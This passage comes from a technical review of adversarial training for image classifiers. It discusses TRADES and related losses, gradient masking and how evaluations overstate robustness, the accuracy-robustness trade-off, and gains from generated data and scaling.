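Cui and colleagues made two changes, both to the squared error. They let it act on the perturbed logits as well. For a clean prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a perturbed one of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the gradient on the perturbed logit of the true class is −0.300 under ordinary KL divergence. If both parts count equally, the change makes it −0.546, so training pulls the perturbed prediction back harder. (Their main motive came from knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of a fixed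 one. The squared error does nothing there, because the fixed network's logits cannot move.)

They also replaced the weights $p_jp_k$, which come from the prediction for a single image, with weights from the average prediction for its class. This matters most for misclassified images. If the clean prediction is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the first class is the true one, the pair of first and third classes has a weight of only 0.01, although separating them may matter for robustness. Class averages are less sensitive to one bad prediction. MART also focuses on misclassified images, but it rescales the whole KL term without changing the relative weights of class pairs.

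The reported robustness on CIFAR was state of the art. However, a leaderboard rank is weak evidence that a loss function is better, because entries also differ in network, data and number of epochs, and any of these can change the score by more than the one or two points in question. A comparison with TRADES using the same code, network, images and schedule is more informative.

### H-consistency losses

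Another group of losses comes from theory. An H-consistency bound answers the objection of Awasthi and colleagues to the TRADES guarantee, because it takes into account the restricted family $\mathcal{H}$ from which training chooses, such as the networks of one architecture. Apart from correction terms called minimizability gaps, it has the form

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{rob}}(\mathcal{H}) \le \Gamma\big(R_s(f)-R^*_s(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

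where $R_s$ is the average surrogate loss, the starred terms are the lowest values within $\mathcal{H}$, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. A network that nearly minimizes the surrogate within its own family then also has nearly the lowest robust error in that family.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) derives such bounds for comp-sum losses and builds smooth adversarial versions of these losses for training. They include cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, and the mean absolute error, which is proportional to $1-p_y$. Generalized cross-entropy lies between the two. Cross-entropy and $1-p_y$ differ most on images that the network gets badly wrong. At $p_y=0.1$, the gradient on the true-class logit is −0.9 for cross-entropy and −0.09 for $1-p_y$, so the image has little effect on training with the second loss. Networks trained with PGD can memorize hard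 images without becoming more robust on new ones, so a loss between the two might help.

Zhong reports that the adversarial comp-sum loss beat TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy in all the settings tested. The comparison is stronger because it uses the tuned TRADES of Gowal and colleagues as its baseline and averages both methods' results over three runs under AutoAttack. Most papers in this field report results for a single network.

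The margin in related work is small, however. A 2023 loss of this kind by Awasthi and colleagues beat their TRADES baseline by 0.41 points under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues published a network with the same architecture that is slightly better than that baseline, and the gain over it is 0.26 points, about one standard deviation of their PGD results. The gain in clean accuracy is larger, at 1.3 points, and is perhaps the better argument for these losses.

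## False robustness in TRADES and related methods, 2018–2026

With equal settings, TRADES and PGD training differ by one or two points of robust accuracy. Gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks, can inflate a model's measured robust accuracy by far more. One-step training often causes gradient masking unintentionally, and multi-step methods that train a network to give similar outputs on clean and perturbed images, such as TRADES, can too.

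### Warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these included an operation with no useful derivative, and others added randomness to the network or its input. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients or averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defences used adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, whose network kept 47% accuracy under attack. Because of these results, stronger testing became standard for new defences.

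The paper also lists signs of masking. Some match the checks described earlier, such as a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one. Another is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradients, so if attacks work better without the gradients, the gradients must be misleading. Masking is also likely if random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.

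*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a failed check with a very large budget. A ResNet-20 for reading ballots still scored 16% against a multi-step attack on the cross-entropy loss, even though the budget of 255/255 let the attacker replace the image with any other.

If accuracy keeps falling as the attacker adds steps and random restarts, the first attack was too weak to measure robustness. This can happen without gradient masking, but a very large fall is a reason to suspect it.

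None of these signs is conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, even though some defences with masked gradients show none of the signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves noted that the list might not cover every case.

### Adversarial logit pairing

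*Adversarial Logit Pairing*, from March 2018, proposed a method (ALP) with an idea similar to that of TRADES, which appeared ten months later. For a batch of $m$ images, its loss is

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x_i')\big\|_2^2$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy on both clean and PGD examples, and $z(x)$ and $z(x')$ are the logits on the clean and perturbed versions of an image. The second term penalizes a network whose logits change under attack.

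TRADES has no cross-entropy term on perturbed images, and it compares probabilities instead of logits. This changes which images contribute most to the penalty. Suppose an attack lowers the logit of the true class by 4 in a three-class model. The ALP penalty is 16 whether the logits go from (10, 0, 0) to (6, 0, 0) or from (2, 0, 0) to (−2, 0, 0). The KL divergence in TRADES is about 0.004 in the first case, where the prediction barely changes, and 1.67 in the second, where the model misclassifies the image.

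TRADES and ALP also use different training attacks. TRADES searches for any perturbation that raises the KL divergence. ALP uses the cross-entropy loss, and its ImageNet attack was targeted, pushing each image towards one chosen wrong class.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted white-box attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255, compared with 3.9% for training on a mix of clean and PGD examples. Those attacks took at most ten steps.

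Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ALP-trained ResNet from the official code release. Raising the number of attack steps from the default, 20, to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

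Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images. In some plots, the ALP-trained network's loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's and dipped near the image. Attacks on the ALP-trained network generally needed more steps to converge, but both networks' accuracy fell to roughly 0% at a perturbation size of 16/255.

The ALP researchers accepted this result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The attack therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but it does not directly refute the published 27.9%. The released model was also an unfavourable example of ALP, because its cross-entropy term used only clean images, whereas the paper mainly recommended a mix of clean and adversarial ones.

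Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, filled this gap by training several versions themselves. They also tested logit squeezing, a cheaper method from the ALP paper that penalizes large logits and needs no training attack. They measured accuracy on 1,000 test images with a budget of 16/255:

| Dataset | Training | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
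|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean images, with ALP | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD examples | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean images, with ALP | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ALP, released model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half PGD examples | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half PGD examples, with ALP | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
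| Tiny ImageNet | PGD examples | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD examples, with ALP | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The ranking under the ten-step attack is badly wrong. Logit squeezing comes first on CIFAR-10 and the released ALP model comes first on Tiny ImageNet, but both lose most of their accuracy under the longer attacks. On MNIST, when Mosbach and colleagues used larger steps, more steps and 10,000 restarts, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 5.0% for logit squeezing, but only from 95.2% to 88.0% for PGD training.

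Adding ALP to PGD training on Tiny ImageNet made almost no difference to robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, but it raised robust accuracy by about four points when half the training images were clean. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether such gains reflected real robustness or came from a distorted loss surface that even their strongest attack could not search properly.

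The rows for clean images with ALP are the most relevant to TRADES, which also applies cross-entropy only to clean images. This version failed on Tiny ImageNet but was more robust than PGD training on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is the training attack, which on Tiny ImageNet always targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Engstrom and colleagues had criticized targeted training attacks because a network can resist changes towards one class and still be vulnerable to changes towards another. Mosbach and colleagues confirmed that untargeted attacks gave better results in adversarial training. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because the two datasets differ in other ways, but it suggests that pairing outputs is safer when the training attack searches for the most harmful change in any direction, as the TRADES attack is meant to do.

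### AutoAttack and the published figures

Two years later, AutoAttack provided a common test for networks whose authors had each chosen their own attack. Croce and Hein found that it reduced robust accuracy by about three points for PGD training and TRADES, but by more than 30 points in eight of the 49 cases. A 2019 network by Wang and Zhang had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, ten points above TRADES. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 26.93%, 17 points below the PGD-trained network.

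The black-box Square Attack should be weaker than the best white-box attack unless a network masks its gradients. On CIFAR-10, it was weaker by 8.8 points on the PGD-trained network and 6.3 points on the TRADES network. On MNIST, it was stronger, leaving the PGD-trained network with 88.56% accuracy, compared with 90.57% under the best white-box attack, and the TRADES network with 92.97%, compared with 93.58%. Both MNIST networks therefore seem to mask their gradients slightly. In the PGD-trained network, the cause may be the filters that threshold single pixels.

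A black-box check can also miss a bad evaluation. A 2020 defence by Kim and Wang had 56.64% accuracy under the white-box attack with cross-entropy and 61.30% under Square Attack, a black-box attack. Because the white-box attack was stronger, the check revealed no problem, but the full ensemble of attacks reduced accuracy to 34.22%. Most of the difference came from changing the loss, since white-box attacks with other losses reduced accuracy to about 35–36%.

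The published TRADES network has also withstood newer attacks. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes an attack that reduces rounding errors in the gradient of cross-entropy. The attack lowered the network's accuracy to 53.27%, slightly above the 53.08% measured under AutoAttack. This is good evidence that the 2019 network is about as robust as AutoAttack indicated, but it covers only one training run.

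### Two runs that differ only in the seed

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained TRADES repeatedly and found that some runs produced networks with masked gradients. The clearest example is a pair of CIFAR-100 networks trained with β = 3. They had the same configuration and differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training:

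| | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Second seed | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 points |

The second network scores higher under PGD-10 but is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Many researchers keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, and doing so here would select the wrong network. This failure is therefore harder to notice than catastrophic overfitting, which a PGD test reveals at once.

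Li and colleagues found that such failures were more likely on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and with a smaller β, a smaller batch size or a larger learning rate. With the standard β = 6, none of six runs failed on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 256, and one of ten failed on CIFAR-100 at a batch size of 128.

These counts are too small to estimate the failure rate precisely. If 39% of all runs failed, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in six runs, or at most one in ten. The true rates are probably much lower, but the counts cannot rule out a failure every few runs. The six CIFAR-10 runs also used twice the batch size of the original TRADES code, which should have made them more stable.

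### Evidence for gradient masking

Li and colleagues used FOSC to measure how closely the attack converged in the unstable runs. FOSC was high, so the attack was stopping well short of convergence and its perturbations were probably far from the worst ones. They also looked at the progress of the inner maximization and at the gradients, and concluded that the cause was gradient masking.

In TRADES, the network can lower the KL term without making its predictions stable, by distorting the loss surface until the ten-step attack no longer finds an $x'$ with a very different prediction. This resembles the degenerate solution described by Tramèr and colleagues.

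A further experiment suggests that the attack loss contributes to the instability. When Li and colleagues replaced the KL attack with a cross-entropy attack and kept the rest of TRADES, the instability disappeared. So the KL penalty in the weight update is not enough to cause it alone, at least in their runs.

The KL attack's starting point may explain why it is more fragile. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in logit $i$ caused by a small perturbation. Then

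$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\big(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta\big)^2, \qquad \bar\Delta=\sum_i p_i\Delta_i$$

For small perturbations, the logit changes are nearly linear in δ, so reversing δ reverses the sign of every $\Delta_i$ and leaves the sum unchanged. The initial random noise therefore largely determines whether the attack makes the true class less or more probable. If a KL attack wastes some of its perturbations on harmless directions, the network can more easily become vulnerable in the other directions.

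This is only a possible mechanism, because the same attack works well in most runs. It also doesn't explain why a smaller β makes failure more likely. Small batches and large learning rates both make weight updates noisier, which might move the weights into a region where the attack fails. Noisier updates would also be consistent with the large differences between seeds.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) did not remove the instability. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, to make the loss flatter with respect to the weights. This flatness evidently does not guarantee that the attack can search the loss surface around each image.

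### Self-healing and the noise repair

In some of the unstable networks, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy closed again later in the same run without intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. A researcher who tests only the final network can therefore miss earlier masking. A network that is sound at one checkpoint may also be masked at the next.

Li and colleagues based a repair on self-healing. They monitor FOSC during training and add Gaussian noise to the input images when FOSC exceeds a threshold. The noise is meant to disrupt the masked state while the network can still leave it. The 2019 stability-training result showed that random noise alone gives almost no robustness to PGD, so the benefit presumably comes from making the training attack effective again.

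The repair does not affect sound training runs, because it acts only when FOSC is high, but its threshold must suit the dataset and network. Li and colleagues also recommend using more stable settings, or retraining with another seed when PGD and AutoAttack disagree.

### How far the finding reaches

All the networks in the study were ResNet-18s, and most runs kept the learning rate constant, unlike the original TRADES code. When Li and colleagues used a decaying learning rate, none of three runs with β = 3 failed. Three runs are only weak evidence that decay prevents failure, but they suggest that TRADES fails less often under ordinary schedules than in the main experiments.

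The WideResNet experiments of Gowal and colleagues are also evidence against widespread false robustness at standard settings. For the original TRADES, the score on their strong test was only 1.9 points below the PGD-40 score, although they chose the better of two runs, which could hide an occasional failure.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that TRADES could fit training images with completely random labels, whereas PGD training failed to converge because its gradients were unstable. This finding and the later instability result can both be correct, because the experiment tested whether training converges, and a TRADES run can converge smoothly and still have masked gradients.

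No independent replication of the instability result seems to have appeared by October 2026. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, lists the result among the main findings on robustness testing and warns against assuming that the default TRADES settings are stable, but retrains no networks. Talluri's software also checks for masking with a measure labelled FOSC, but it computes only the average length of the gradient. The real FOSC can be zero even when the gradient is long. The software flagged two networks, including the one-step network of Wong and colleagues. AutoAttack had lowered that network's reported accuracy by just 2.85 points, about as much as for PGD-trained networks.

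Researchers still use TRADES as a baseline, usually with the safer settings. Teymourian and colleagues set β = 6 in all their experiments. *ExGrad* (2026) varied β from 3 to 9 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 50.23% to 53.12%. The low score at β = 3 shows no sign of the inflated PGD accuracy that Li and colleagues saw, although PGD scores alone cannot rule out masking.

*ExGrad* also shows that PGD can mislead about a new method even without a collapse. In one comparison, raising the radius parameter R from 0.8 to 1.0 increased the method's lead over AWP under PGD-20 from 0.45 to 3.25 points, but its AutoAttack accuracy was higher at 0.8. Tuning R with PGD-20 would therefore have selected a less robust network.

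### Checking a TRADES run

A few tests would have exposed the failures above at moderate cost:

1. During training, measure FOSC for a cross-entropy PGD attack on the same few hundred held-out images after every epoch. Look for a sudden rise relative to earlier epochs. There is no universal threshold, because FOSC depends on the budget, the image size and the scale of the gradients.
2. Run AutoAttack on about 1,000 held-out images for each checkpoint that might become the final network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, expect a score three to five points below PGD-10. Treat a gap of ten points or more as a failed run, even if the PGD score is the best so far.
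3. Compare Square Attack with PGD. If Square Attack gives the lower accuracy, the gradients are probably masked.
4. Repeat PGD with at least 100 steps, several restarts and a margin loss, then with much larger budgets. Accuracy should level off as steps increase and reach zero as the budget grows.
5. Train at least three seeds and report the AutoAttack result for each.
6. If a run fails, retrain with a decaying learning rate, a larger batch or β = 6. If a small β is essential, generate the training examples with cross-entropy instead of KL divergence.

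## The cost in accuracy and the effect of data and compute, 2018–2026

A larger β makes a TRADES run less likely to fail, but it also lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β, a budget of 0.031 and ten attack steps. The table gives seven of their results. Its last column divides the gain in robust accuracy since the previous row by the loss in clean accuracy:

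| β | Clean | PGD-20 | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

Raising β from 2 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by about as much as it raises robust accuracy. Each further step lowers clean accuracy by more than it raises robust accuracy. The last gain in robust accuracy, 0.39 points, is barely larger than the reported uncertainty of the β = 5 result (0.33), so it may not be real.

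The best choice of β depends on how often someone attacks the system. Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs comes from an attacker. Going from β = 3 to β = 5 gains 0.97 points on those inputs and loses 2.10 points on the rest, so it raises overall accuracy only if $0.97q > 2.10(1-q)$, or $q$ above 68%. Going from β = 0.1 to β = 1 raises overall accuracy when $q$ is above 19%. In most real systems $q is far below 19%, so it matters a lot whether the loss on ordinary inputs can be avoided.

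On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same sweep lowers clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, while robust accuracy rises from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the easier task, but the size of the network matters too. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained two MNIST networks with β = 6. Compared with ordinary training, clean accuracy fell from 99.20% to 97.54% in the smaller network but rose slightly, from 99.51% to 99.59%, in the larger one.

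### A model in which the cost is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, for example 95%. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

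With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features and give little weight to the strong one.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and their average then points to the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

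Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can get around this. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. One can see where the 19% comes from as follows:

1. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one.
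2. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs. Even if all its mistakes fall on this 5%, it follows the weak features on at least four-fifths of them.
3. In the other 95%, the strong feature is right. The attacker reverses the weak features, which makes these inputs look exactly like the ones in line 1.
4. The classifier cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and is now wrong. It gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19%.

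More training data would not help, because the bound holds even for someone who knows the whole distribution. The training method does matter. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this model, ordinary training of a linear support vector machine gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both.

They looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training did not. An ordinary classifier restricted to well-correlated pixels was robust without adversarial training, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust. This is decent evidence that weak features matter on MNIST, but it doesn't show that accurate classification of photographs requires them.

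### Separated classes

Yang and colleagues argued that robustness on standard image datasets does not inherently require a loss of accuracy. They measured the l-infinity distance between each image and the nearest image with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. Perturbing two images can make them identical only if they lie within $2\varepsilon = 0.062$ of each other, so the classes are more than three times as far apart as they need to be. On SVHN, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three bad examples out of 73,257.

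If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by picking the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. A CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. A perturbation of 0.031 changes each distance by at most 0.031, so the perturbed image is within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, and the prediction stays the same.

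This classifier requires the full membership of every class, including the test images, so it shows that a robust classifier exists but can't be used in practice. The separation is also a weak condition. A distance of 0.212 in the l-infinity norm means only that at least one of the 3,072 colour values differs by 54 levels, and photographs of different things nearly always differ by that much somewhere. Separation therefore allows a robust boundary to exist but doesn't make it easy to learn.

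Both theorems are correct, and they don't conflict because they concern different distributions. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distributions of the weak features overlap, so the classes are not separated. Their bound also applies only when the budget is at least $2\eta$, which is enough to reverse the weak features. Yang and colleagues concede that they measured only the images in the datasets. Two classes might still come close together in the full distribution, but too rarely to appear in a test set.

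Yang and colleagues point to poor generalization as the reason training does not find a good classifier, if one exists. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy on the training images and 83.51% on the test images. Under PGD-10, the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 points. They tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised PGD-10 accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With PGD training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. Gaps this large suggest robust overfitting, so early stopping might have given much of the same benefit.

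### Does the definition create the conflict?

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, traced part of the trade-off to the way researchers define robust error. Let $t(x)$ be the true class probabilities for an image and $p(x)$ the model's prediction. PGD training in effect minimizes the average of

$$\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

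which compares the prediction on the *perturbed* image with the truth about the *clean* one. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.6, 0.4) for some perturbed version. A perfect model, one that outputs the true probabilities everywhere, still has a loss of at least 0.226 here. It could reduce that loss by becoming less accurate about the perturbed image.

Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares both at the same point:

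$$\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(t(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Under this definition, the perfect model has zero error. So does the Bayes classifier for Zhang and colleagues' toy distribution, although its robust error is 100% under the usual definition.

Nobody knows $t(x')$ for real photographs, so SCORE cannot be a training loss as it stands. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance, one that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Write $M$ for the usual robust error measured with that distance, $S$ for the self-consistent one, and $C$ for the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Then

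$$|M - C| \;\le\; S \;\le\; M + C$$

Reducing $M$ lowers the upper limit on $S$, which justifies the usual training until $M$ reaches $C$. Below $C$, the lower limit on $S$ starts to rise because the model has become smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional example with $C \approx 0.12$, $S$ fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and then rose while $M$ kept falling.

Pang and colleagues suggest that this may explain robust overfitting, though they don't call the explanation conclusive. It fits only loosely, because in robust overfitting accuracy on test images falls even under the usual definition, whereas $M$ kept improving in their example.

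The new definition led Pang and colleagues to replace the KL divergence with a squared error. This change, together with a million generated images, put their networks near the top of RobustBench in 2022. How much the definition itself matters for photographs depends on $C$. If perturbations of 8/255 never changed what an image shows, $C$ would be close to zero and the two definitions would nearly agree. Pang and colleagues also accept that some trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

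### How correct extra data can hurt

Limited data can cause a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when a model could achieve both perfectly. Raghunathan and colleagues showed this with linear regression, where adding correctly labeled training examples can make the model less accurate.

Suppose the true function of three inputs is $1\cdot x_1 + 0\cdot x_2 + \theta_3 x_3$. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which determines $\theta_3$ but not the other two weights. The training procedure picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0. If we add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1, the procedure sets them both to 0.5.

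The first weight has improved, from 0 to 0.5, but the second has gone from exactly right to wrong by 0.5. If $x_1$ has variance 1 and $x_2$ has variance 9 (both with mean zero and uncorrelated), the expected squared error on new inputs is

| Solution | First two weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra example | (0, 0) | 1.0 |
| With it, smallest weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
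| With it, closest predictions to the first solution | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 |

The second row is worse because the preference for the smallest weights treats the two inputs alike, although errors in the second weight matter nine times as much. With enough examples to determine all the weights, this preference would have no effect and the loss in accuracy would disappear. Adversarial training also adds correctly labeled examples, so a similar effect may occur in neural networks.

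The third row shows the remedy, robust self-training. It keeps the constraint from the extra example but chooses the solution whose predictions on typical inputs differ least from the first model's. The true function also satisfies the constraint, so this choice can only bring the predictions closer to the truth. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for this kind of regression, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its clean error.

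Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but began to reduce it as the set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy shrinks with more CIFAR-10 data, which seems to conflict with the earlier result, though both can be true. They cite a 2020 analysis by Yifei Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then vanishes.

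### Unlabelled images

Estimating how a model behaves on typical inputs requires many images but no labels. Yair Carmon and colleagues, one of three groups to propose robust self-training in 2019, used 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They first trained an ordinary network on the labelled CIFAR-10 images and used it to predict a label for each unlabelled one. They then trained a second network adversarially on all the images, with TRADES as the loss.

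Raghunathan and colleagues compared variants with a WideResNet-28-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Extra images | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency penalty only | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
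| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, TRADES gained 7.7 points of robust accuracy and 5.7 points of clean accuracy, whereas no value of β improves both. The predicted labels are important for this gain. A network trained only to keep its predictions stable on the unlabelled images, without learning their labels, gained about one point of robust accuracy over TRADES and lost clean accuracy.

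Adversarial training still reduced clean accuracy, but by less. Ordinary training benefits from the same images, so the right baseline is its accuracy with them, 96.4%. Against that baseline, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 7.9, and TRADES lowered it by 6.7 instead of 11.2.

PGD-20 somewhat overstates how robust these networks are. Gowal and colleagues later trained a network of the same size with TRADES and 500,000 such images, and it scored 59.45% under a test about as strong as AutoAttack.

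### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Dongxian Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, is another way to narrow the gap between training and test robustness. With $v$ for the change in the weights, the PGD version of the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where the change in each layer may be at most a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. One update goes as follows:

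1. Run the usual attack to find a perturbed version of each image in the batch.
2. Move the weights a small step in the direction that *raises* the loss on the perturbed images.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at these worse weights.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with that gradient.

A solution in a flat region of the loss is thought to depend less on the particular training images. The procedure is the same for TRADES, except that the loss is the clean cross-entropy plus the KL term. Each update needs about one more forward and backward pass, which is little computation compared with a ten-step attack.

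With extra data, an AWP network scored 60.04% on RobustBench, about half a point above the TRADES network of Gowal and colleagues, although the two training set-ups also differ in other ways. The record networks described next average the weights over training instead of using AWP.

### Generated images

Useful unlabelled photographs are hard to find in large numbers. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues saw robust accuracy drop slightly when they went from 500,000 web images to a million. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images, removed this limit, because a model trained on CIFAR-10 can keep generating new images in the same style for as long as it is run.

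Robust accuracy under AutoAttack has risen as follows:

| Network | Training loss | Architecture | Extra images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | TRADES, β = 6 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 53.08% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | TRADES | WideResNet-70-16 | Web images | 65.88% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | TRADES, β = 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | 70.69% |
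| Compute-matched network, 2024 | TRADES, β = 5 | WideResNet-82-8 | Generated | 71.59% |
| Record network, 2024 | TRADES, β = 5 | WideResNet-94-16 | Generated | 73.71% |

(ShengYun Peng and colleagues also raised the 2023 result to 71.07% by changing the architecture.)

The two 2024 networks come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their training recipe is close to the original 2019 version of TRADES, and each attack takes ten PGD steps of size 2/255. The main additions are weight averaging, slightly softened labels, a smooth activation function and far more data. The record network was trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones.

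Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, compared with 84.92% for the original TRADES network. Natural error has fallen from 15.1% to 6.3% and boundary error from 31.8% to 20.0%. Such large drops in both would be unexpected if reducing one necessarily increased the other at this budget. The network is also much larger, though, so the improvement is not due to data alone. Ordinary training now reaches close to 100% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about six points higher than this network.

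The record seems to have lasted, since the WideResNet-94-16 that ranked first on RobustBench in 2026 is presumably the same model. If so, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defence was still trained with TRADES seven years after the method appeared.

### Scaling laws

The 2024 study was mainly an attempt to predict how far more data and computation can go. The researchers trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images from seven generators. They rated each generator by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ from real ones and is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

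$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{e}$$

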